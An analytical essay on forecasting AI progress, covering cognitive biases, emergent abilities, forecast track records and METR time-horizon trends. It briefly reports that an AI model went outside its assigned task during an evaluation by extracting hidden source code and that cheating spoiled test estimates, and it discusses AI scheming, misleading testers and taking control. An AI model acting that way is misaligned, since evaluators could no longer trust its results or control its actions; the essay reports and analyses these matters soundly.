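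How much people underestimate exponential growth depends on how they learn about it. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students at Utrecht a series that shrank exponentially, and the typical student's estimate reflected more than half of the true exponent. The best quarter of students were about right. People might therefore understand a trend in AI better if they saw the cost of a fixed task falling than if they saw a capability score rising.

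People also underestimate exponential growth less when they are given doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people how far a disease would spread. Of those told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median answer was 15,000 when the correct one was about a million. Of those told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, 67% guessed too low, and the median answer was 256,000. When cases doubled only every eight days, the median answer was slightly too high.

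Logarithmic charts, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line, can reverse people's usual tendency to underestimate it. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people underestimated future growth on ordinary charts but overestimated it on logarithmic ones. However, participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* came close to the right answer on logarithmic charts. AI researchers often use these charts, so their readers may not have the usual bias.

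### Loans and infections

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) also finds the bias outside the laboratory, in American household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Respondents estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who answered $1,200 might have said 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower pays off part of the $1,000 every month instead of owing all of it for the whole year.

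Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. They also gained more from financial advice. Levy and Tasoff (2015) add in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that these households had lower net worth, but no more long-term debt relative to their income. The surveys can't prove that the bias caused these differences, but they are what one would expect if it did.

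*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies of American participants in late March 2020. In one, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

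In another study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group directly estimated how many cases there would be after 15 days. The other group first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and its final estimates were 173% higher. This group was also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. The result is encouraging because earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people were more ready to learn about exponential growth when it threatened them personally.

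But the epidemic did not keep doubling every three days. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March. Five more doublings would have brought the total to 6.4 million by mid-April, but the actual figure was below 700,000, partly because people had begun to stay at home. A forecast that assumed the same number of new cases every day would have been much closer. So a person with the bias can make a better forecast than someone who does the exponential arithmetic correctly.

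### What exponential growth bias implies about AI

Suppose some measure of AI capability keeps doubling every four months. After two years, it would be 64 times as high. Someone who saw it rise from half a unit to one unit in the last four months, and expected it to rise by another half unit every four months, would predict only a fourfold rise. The experiments are good evidence that many people would make this sort of mistake, especially if they relied on intuition.

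The experiments are no evidence that AI will keep doubling. Teichman and Zamir point out that people often dispute whether a real process is exponential at all, and that growth in a closed system eventually stops or follows an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Take one quantity that doubles every year from a starting value of 1, and another that starts in the same way but can never exceed 1,000:

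| Years | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, the two curves differ by only 3%, less than the error in most measurements of AI. To know which curve AI is on, we would need to know about the factors that affect its progress, such as the supply of chips and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The bias also has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, since their forecast depends on how quickly people and institutions adjust. Even if they predicted every benchmark correctly, they could be right or wrong about the speed of adjustment.

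### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave nearly 500 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the students had inherited a large sum and had to choose between a moderately risky company, a very risky company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read only that they had inherited money, while others read that most of it was already in one of these investments and would cost almost nothing to move. Students were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already there, and the effect was stronger when there were more alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the typical member of a pension scheme for American college teachers had never changed how their contributions were invested.

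Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo (1991) studied electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with frequent power cuts. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second ranked their current service above every alternative. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other group's level of service, even though customers with a reliable supply would have paid 30% less for the less reliable service. Some customers had probably adapted to what they had, but such a symmetrical result is hard to explain without some bias.

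These studies concern what people choose, whereas the dispute about AI is largely about what will happen. A person can prefer the present and still expect it to end. Status quo bias could still affect forecasts indirectly, if people find it easier to believe in the future they prefer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments did not test this, because the students did not have to predict anything. Predicting that things will stay the same is also often sensible. For example, most countries that were at peace last year are at peace this year.

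Status quo bias has a clearer effect on policy, where it may make extreme outcomes more likely. Companies are already developing AI as fast as they can, so someone with the bias might oppose a pause just because it would be a change. Another person with the bias might oppose the technology because it threatens a familiar way of life. The direction of the bias depends on whether a person sees the status quo as the world without advanced AI or as the race to build it.

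### The end-of-history illusion

People may also expect too little change in themselves. *The End of History Illusion* (Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the previous ten years, while others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The study compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, for example, since both concerned the decade between 30 and 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

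In another of their studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people pay too much for future opportunities to enjoy what they like now.

Critics objected that the main surveys compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people for ten years, and relied on memory, which can exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their results with a survey that tested the personalities of the same Americans about a decade apart. Those Americans had changed about as much as participants in the main surveys remembered changing. This check covered only personality, so it did not answer the objection for values or tastes.

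A single prediction can also hide how much change a person expects. Suppose a woman has an even chance of becoming ten points more or ten points less outgoing by the time she is 40. Her best single prediction is that her score will stay the same, even though it is certain to change by ten points. If researchers ask her to fill in a personality test as her future self, she will appear to expect no change. Averaging a two-peaked AI forecast hides the expected change in the same way.

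Even if the illusion is real, it concerns people's own characters, and people who misjudge how their taste in music will change might still predict technological change well. At most, the study shows that remembering a lot of change is not enough to make people expect more.

### The anthropic shadow

Another reason to think that people expect too much stability is that they can only observe a history in which humanity survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the historical record therefore understates the risk of events that could have killed our ancestors, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The effect is greatest for the most lethal events and for the most recent ones, because after an older disaster there has been more time for life to recover and for observers to evolve.

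For example, suppose that a certain kind of disaster kills everyone on a planet 90% of the time. Nobody knows whether the chance that it strikes a planet in a given period is 50% or only 10%. If there were 1,000 planets like Earth, the results on average would be:

| | Chance of disaster is 50% | Chance of disaster is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with no disaster | 500 | 900 |
| Planets that survive a disaster | 50 | 10 |
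| Planets where everyone dies | 450 | 90 |
| Survivors whose planet had no disaster | 91% | 99% |

If the chance is 50%, only 9% of the surviving planets have a disaster in their past. Survivors who took that 9% as the true rate would underestimate the danger by more than a factor of five. They also seem to learn very little from a calm history, because almost all survivors have one at either rate. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates, and compared only the shares of survivors with calm histories (91% and 99%), would still put the chance of the higher rate at 48%.

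Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Proponents often compare the shadow to survivorship bias. An investor who studies only the funds that still exist will overestimate how well funds perform, because the failed funds are missing. Thomas denies that we make a similar mistake when we use the historical record to estimate the risk of extinction.

The table shows why. Comparing 91% with 99% treats the planet's survival as given, but survival is also evidence about the chance of disaster. If that chance is 50%, only 550 planets in 1,000 survive, compared with 910 if it is 10%. The planet both survived and had no disaster, which is true of 500 planets in 1,000 at the higher rate and 900 at the lower one. If the two rates were equally likely to begin with, the probability of the higher one should therefore fall to 500/1,400, or 36%. Someone who had never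 heard of the anthropic shadow would get the same answer by treating the absence of past disasters as ordinary evidence.

The anthropic shadow can be defended if the universe contains a great many such planets, because some observers would then exist whichever rate was correct. If we reason as though we were picked at random from all the observers who exist, the answer depends on the share of them with a calm history and is again 48%. If we also give more weight to theories on which more observers exist, the answer returns to 36%. Philosophers disagree about which rule to use. I find Thomas's calculation the natural one for a single planet. For many planets, the case for the shadow is no stronger than the case for the first rule.

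In any event, the argument has little bearing on AI. Nobody built powerful AI in the past, so the historical record would contain no AI catastrophes whether the technology was safe or deadly. The anthropic shadow might matter more to estimates of other dangers that contribute to the yearly risk of extinction, such as nuclear war. For asteroids, the Moon's craters provide better evidence than Earth's record, because they would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

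### Biases towards drama

Some biases make the future seem more eventful than it will be. People may overrate the importance of their own time, as deBoer warns with his temporal Copernican principle. There is also good evidence that people see large changes where there are none. *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. But people's survey answers about how well those around them behaved stayed about the same over the decades. A person can apparently overestimate change in society while underestimating change in themselves, as in the end-of-history illusion.

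Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). Films and novels influence which futures people find realistic, but writers choose plots because they are entertaining. A war between human heroes and killer robots makes a better film than everyone dying without warning or a struggle. Bostrom concluded that people should shift some probability from exciting disasters to dull ones, which might raise their estimate of the total risk of extinction. The bias is usually taken as a reason to be more sceptical of dramatic AI scenarios. A future in which nothing much happens also makes a poor film, so correcting for the bias could equally raise people's estimate of the probability of a moderate outcome.

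The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, even though the second outcome includes the first. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

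People make the same mistake with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman had students choose a sequence of colors and win money if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it is less likely to appear, but 65% of the students bet on it, probably because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

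Readers of detailed stories about AI are prone to this fallacy. Suppose a scenario has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole scenario has about a 48% chance, but readers who find every step believable may think it much more likely. The same problem applies equally to a detailed story about AI spreading gently through the economy, with wise regulators and retrained workers.

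Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, describes two opposite errors. People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, but underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. For example, if there were seven independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 52%. A reader could therefore be right to doubt each story of AI catastrophe and still underestimate the chance of some catastrophe. Whether this applies to AI depends on how many routes there are and how independent they are. If every route required AI systems to scheme against their developers, for example, the routes would be strongly correlated.

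The same chapter gives a reason to think people underestimate large disasters. Dams and levees make floods less frequent, so people feel safe and build more on low ground, and the floods that do come cause more damage. Yudkowsky concludes that people treat their experience of small hazards as an upper limit on how bad things can get, when they should take it as a sign that larger ones are possible. He is right that the largest flood so far is a poor guide to the largest possible flood, but it does not follow that every small hazard has a much larger version.

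### What an argument from bias can establish

A bias can explain why someone holds a belief, but the belief may still be true. Suppose a woman thinks the evidence she has read about AI supports a 30% chance of an extreme outcome. She also has a strong feeling that the world will go on much as before, and thinks she would be three times as likely to have this feeling if the outcome were going to be moderate. Treating the feeling as evidence lowers her estimate to 12.5%. If a psychologist then convinces her that she would have had the same feeling whatever was going to happen, she should go back to 30%. She has no reason to go above 30%, because a feeling she would have had either way is not evidence for an extreme outcome.

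A forecaster can correct for a bias only if she knows the size and direction of the error it causes. Exponential growth bias comes closest to meeting this condition because researchers have measured it, though the error varies with the person, the growth rate and the chart. Nobody has measured how much status quo bias or good-story bias affects forecasts about AI.

Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning against using psychology to dismiss an opponent. Almost any uncomfortable idea resembles some known bias, so someone who knows many biases can find a reason to reject whatever they dislike. He recommends pointing out factual mistakes first, and asks why the psychology should matter if there aren't any. This is good advice for both sides, since neither calling AI researchers doomsday prophets nor saying that economists cannot understand exponentials identifies a mistake in the growth equation.

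Biases that pull in opposite directions may not cancel out. Suppose the woman suspects that her feeling for stability has made her odds three times too low and that vivid stories have made them three times too high. If both suspicions are right, she should stay at 30%. If only the first is right, she should be at 56%, and if only the second is right, at 12.5%. She doesn't know which suspicions are right, so she should let new evidence move her estimate more easily.

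People also tend to be overconfident in their estimates. Yudkowsky reports an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. A forecaster can correct for this bias by widening her range, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes but also to outcomes more ordinary than she expected.

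Preventing a bias is usually better than correcting for it afterwards, but knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it. Participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* greatly underestimated growth on ordinary charts, even though the coronavirus epidemic had made people highly aware of how hard exponential growth is to grasp. Lammers and colleagues found that working through the growth in steps helped the people they tested. Other biases need different methods. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of each step in a story, then list the separate routes to the same result and estimate the chance that at least one happens. To test for status quo bias, a person can imagine that the proposed change has already happened and ask whether they would want to reverse it.

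Which bias a person should worry about most also depends on how they came to their view. Someone who has spent years reading vivid, detailed AI scenarios should be especially careful about the conjunction fallacy, while someone who dismissed the subject in a minute has more reason to suspect a bias towards stability.

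## How well intuition predicts more capable AI

Even an unbiased forecaster has to judge future AI systems from experience with weaker ones. Some writers think this experience becomes worthless once AI is smarter than people. Others reply that we often predict the success of people who are better than us at something, and that much of what researchers learned from small AI systems has held for larger ones.

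### Chimpanzees and skyscrapers

On Wait But Why, Urban argues that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do. He compares people facing one with a chimpanzee facing a skyscraper. The chimpanzee can get used to the building, but it will never understand that people built it, because everything that size in its world is part of nature. Running its brain thousands of times faster would not help. Urban imagines a staircase of intelligence on which a machine two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. People could not follow the machine's thinking even if it tried to explain.

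The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a similar claim two decades earlier. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They could once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster than ours from one that thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only faster minds.

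Vinge and Urban both make predictions about superhuman AI despite claiming that nothing can be known about it. Vinge predicts that the change will be faster than any earlier technical revolution, that nobody will be able to confine a superhuman machine and that competition will defeat any attempt to ban one. Urban thinks superintelligence will probably lead to an extreme outcome for humanity. If we knew nothing about what such a machine would do, we would have no reason to expect an extreme outcome over a moderate one. The comparison with chimpanzees better supports the narrower claim that we will fail to foresee particular inventions and methods.

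Comparing people to chimpanzees may exaggerate the gap between people and more capable AI. People can follow many things they could never have invented. A student can check a proof in an afternoon that took mathematicians centuries to find, because writing and mathematics, which chimpanzees lack, break a long argument into short steps. It is also possible to predict some of what a mind will do without understanding it. A crow can learn that a farmer will chase it away from the seed, even though it knows nothing about farming.

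### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess players have a precise way to predict the success of someone stronger. In the Elo system, each player has a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
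|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A gap of 400 points therefore gives the stronger player about 0.91 points a game. In an 11-game match with no draws, the weaker player would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of winning. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast but can't use it to predict the opening move.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains how we can predict the outcome of someone's actions without predicting the actions themselves. Suppose he watches Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same move for either player, the one that looks best to him, but because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't guess where the friend driving will turn, but can be confident of arriving at the airport. Kasparov has said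 on Conversations with Tyler that the best human players no longer play against machines, because "you know the outcome".

This kind of forecast requires knowing the agent's goal. Kasparov wants to win, and the friend wants to reach the airport. A passenger who did not know where the friend wanted to go could not predict where they would end up, however much they trusted the friend's driving. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that a superintelligence will get what it wants still has to find out what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this problem by arguing that almost any goal would lead an AI to use up the resources people need. Their argument depends on that premise, and chess provides no evidence for it.

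It also requires fixed rules. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky 2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI agent with access to a computer is not confined in this way. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the task its testers had set by extracting hidden source code.

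Greater skill does not always change the result, even in a game with a known goal and fixed rules. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much cleverer. The chess comparison supports the case for extreme outcomes only if running a company or winning a war is more like chess than noughts and crosses. Narayanan and Kapoor think many important tasks are closer to noughts and crosses, because skilled people already perform near the best possible level.

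### Steinhardt on changes of quantity and quality

If we can't work out from first principles what stronger AI systems will do, the obvious alternative is to study weaker ones and extend the trends. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays by the Berkeley machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, considers how far to trust this method. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, a small lump of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Similarly, a highway might carry 10,000 cars in 15 minutes but need more than an hour for 20,000.

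Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, gives several examples of qualitative change in AI. Researchers had proposed statistical translation as early as 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988, after computer storage had become much cheaper. More computing power then made deep neural networks practical. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. In a phenomenon known as grokking, a small network trained on arithmetic-like problems got every training example right after 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. At around 100,000 steps, it suddenly began to solve those too.

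Steinhardt dates his four main examples of broken trends in AI to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He infers that trends are breaking more and more often, so anyone who forecasts by extending trends should expect more frequent breaks. The examples are good evidence that surprises happen but poor evidence of how often, because he chose them himself and recent events are easier to remember. Steinhardt admits both weaknesses, though he expects the pattern to hold under a more careful count.

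He therefore recommends using several guides at once: current AI; humans, the only example so far of general intelligence; and thought experiments, like Yudkowsky's, about an idealised system that pursues its goal perfectly. Each misleads, because current systems lack abilities that later ones will have, humans have a particular evolutionary history, and no real system optimises perfectly. A thought experiment can still suggest a problem to look for before any existing system has it.

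Later in the series, Steinhardt argues that experimental findings often still hold when the scale changes. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a neural network misidentifies them. Networks have since changed a great deal, but as far as he knew in 2022, they all still had this weakness, and the same partial remedy worked on all of them. A more striking example comes from biology, where a group of researchers in the last century chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, against the advice of colleagues who thought such viruses were too simple to be informative. Much of what the group and its successors learned about genes also holds for humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

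These two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of findings. If an experiment shows how something works, its result may hold wherever the same mechanism operates. A system's measured performance is a weaker guide to a larger system, which may use a different mechanism.

The biological comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that biologists already knew a lot about people, so they could tell which facts about bacteria were likely to carry over. Aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent life reproduces by splitting in two. AI researchers are more like the aliens, since nobody has seen a superintelligence. Steinhardt also accepts that experiments would become unreliable if a system smarter than its testers set out to mislead them. He thinks the task is to avoid ever building such a system.

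### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The dispute over emergent abilities concerns how well the results of small language models predict what large ones can do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue.

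Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), answered that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors on different digits are independent, its score is the tenth power of its accuracy on one digit:

| Accuracy on each digit | Answers with all ten digits right |
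|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from 50% to 70%, but a researcher who scores only complete answers will see almost no change, followed by a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how many digits were right, the improvement became gradual. Any pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with a model's size and a test that reports only whether the score is above a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

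This explanation accounts for some jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions, measuring both how many questions a model got right and the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Both measures stayed flat until the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved, so the turning point remained even with the smoother measure.

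*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a different cause. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, from different random starting points, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that could add the longer numbers and one for those that couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got bigger.

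For example, suppose that successful models score 90% and the others score 0. If 40% of models succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size may see a sudden breakthrough between these two sizes, at some other size, or not at all. The two clusters of scores remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the jumps. But the size at which a single series of models improves depends partly on chance. The ability to learn the task at all appeared abruptly, at sizes well below those at which most models succeeded.

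They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They reset its upper layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 models scored close to zero, while others did at least as well as random guessing. The second group did better mostly because it had learned to reply in the required format, so a large jump in a test score can reflect a very modest ability.

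In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models of 14 million to 410 million parameters as they learned, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, a model had to notice that a sequence was repeating and supply the next number. All ten models learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Models gained the ability when they learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. This happened at unpredictable times, but earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied these attention patterns from a model that had just learned a task into its previous version, that version could do most of the task too.

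*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting how a larger model will do on a particular task remains hard even with carefully chosen measures. Some methods help, such as one described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) that measures tiny chances of success on each problem. A single attempt will rarely distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts from one that never solves it, but repeated attempts can reveal the difference. The sceptics have shown that many apparent leaps were gradual improvements, though later experiments found some abrupt ones. Those experiments used models far smaller than today's best, so we can't use them to estimate how often the largest models gain an ability abruptly.

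Overall progress can be smooth even when single abilities change suddenly. If a test covers a thousand skills and each appears abruptly at a different time, the total score will rise almost steadily. This helps explain why forecasts of broad averages tend to be more reliable than forecasts of particular tasks. But a smooth average is little help in predicting when one dangerous skill, such as writing an effective computer virus, will appear.

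### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several tests from people with good forecasting records. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025. But progress at recognising images altered to fool the model was slower than they expected.

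More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked people to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The typical expert forecast 3.4 hours, the typical member of the public 3 hours, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) 3.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and the experts' forecast would be right only if the record rose by just another 10% in almost eight months.

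The institute had also held a forecasting tournament in 2022. One question was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. This counts in favour of the experts, who had thought the result almost four times as likely. But one surprise can't show that either group was badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

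These failures are also less independent than they look. Two of the three concern mathematics, and a forecaster who underestimated how much language models would gain from more training would have been wrong about both. The three failures are good evidence that experienced forecasters can be far too cautious about AI tests, but we can't use them to calculate how much to correct the next forecast.

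### Forecasts that were too high

Early forecasts of superhuman AI predicted it much too soon. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 20th century. Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years. To avoid making a promise that could always be postponed, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years away.

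Forecasts about particular uses of AI have failed too. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the number of radiologists has grown since. The same year, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Both men knew the technology well, and it did improve. They underestimated the gap between a good demonstration and a system that could do the whole job in every situation.

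In a more careful check, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years after its starting point would take about three. Progress was still very fast, so a forecast that AI would stop improving would have been less accurate. The grading is weak evidence about the later chapters, in which AI takes over AI research, because those describe conditions that did not exist in 2025.

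### Extending a trend

A forecaster can avoid relying on intuition by measuring past progress and assuming that it will continue at the same rate. The best-known measure for doing this with AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time. According to METR, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of about three months since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

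The choice of rate matters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows. About 8.4 months remained in the year when the survey opened. With a doubling time of seven months, 1.5 hours would grow to

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is the experts' forecast almost exactly. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, it would double twice and reach 6 hours. The experts may have arrived at their number in some other way, but it is what they would have got from the older trend. A person can therefore extrapolate correctly and still be too low, because the trend has changed.

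METR's test is also reaching its limits, because most of its tasks take a skilled person less than a day. METR could establish only that the early Claude Mythos has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also made its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. As a result, the trend has no reliable recent points at a time when people especially want to know whether it is speeding up.

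If the true figure in May 2026 was 16 hours, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 more doublings. AI would then be able to complete half of all month-long software tasks by mid-2027 at the faster rate (about 14 months) or mid-2028 at the slower one (about 24 months). That ten-month difference matters less than whether either rate will continue, which a curve fitted to past results can't show. To judge that, a forecaster needs to know what is driving the trend, and whether those drivers could run short, as chips and data might, or accelerate themselves, as automated research might.

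Trends in general measures are also easier to extend than trends in particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the rules linking computing power to a model's error in predicting text become much noisier and less reliable when researchers use them to predict success at specific tasks. Further training after the main run can change a model's performance greatly with little extra computing power, so two models trained with about the same computing power may have very different abilities.

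### Test scores and effects on society

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI were about test scores, while most that overestimated it were about when AI would do something in the world. Hinton's remark shows how easily people confuse the two. He could have been right about how well AI would read scans and still wrong about radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Someone who corrects for the underestimates by expecting everything sooner will make the overestimates worse.

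There is also much less evidence on how well people predict AI's social effects. Forecasters can check their predictions against hundreds of test scores, each settled on a known date. Questions such as whether AI will prove as important as electricity take decades to answer, and people may still disagree then. The best check available so far on these predictions is whether forecasters have changed their minds.

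In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale whose highest level, 10, is reserved for events like the rise of humans. The average answer rose by 0.07 among the public, 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower than the experts. Most people barely changed their answer, though 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

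These revisions show that nine months of news made AI seem more important to the people who follow it, but not that the earlier answers were wrong. If the same forecasters raised their estimates year after year, there would be better reason to suspect them of underreacting, since a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. Two surveys are too few to establish such a pattern. The forecasters were also probably responding to news about what AI can do, so their revisions depend on the link between AI's abilities and its social effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

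### The first dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Soares think that experience with weaker AI will be a poor guide to AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to do this, but the methods have to work on the first system that can. Developers of ordinary technology learn from accidents, but in their view a failure here would leave nobody alive to do so. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach to repair after launch.

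Experiments on weaker AI systems can mislead because a system that could not succeed in taking control has nothing to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do if it could succeed. Zhao and colleagues also found that random variation can give one model an ability that another model of the same size, with the same training data, lacks. Test results from one model therefore may not fully apply to the next.

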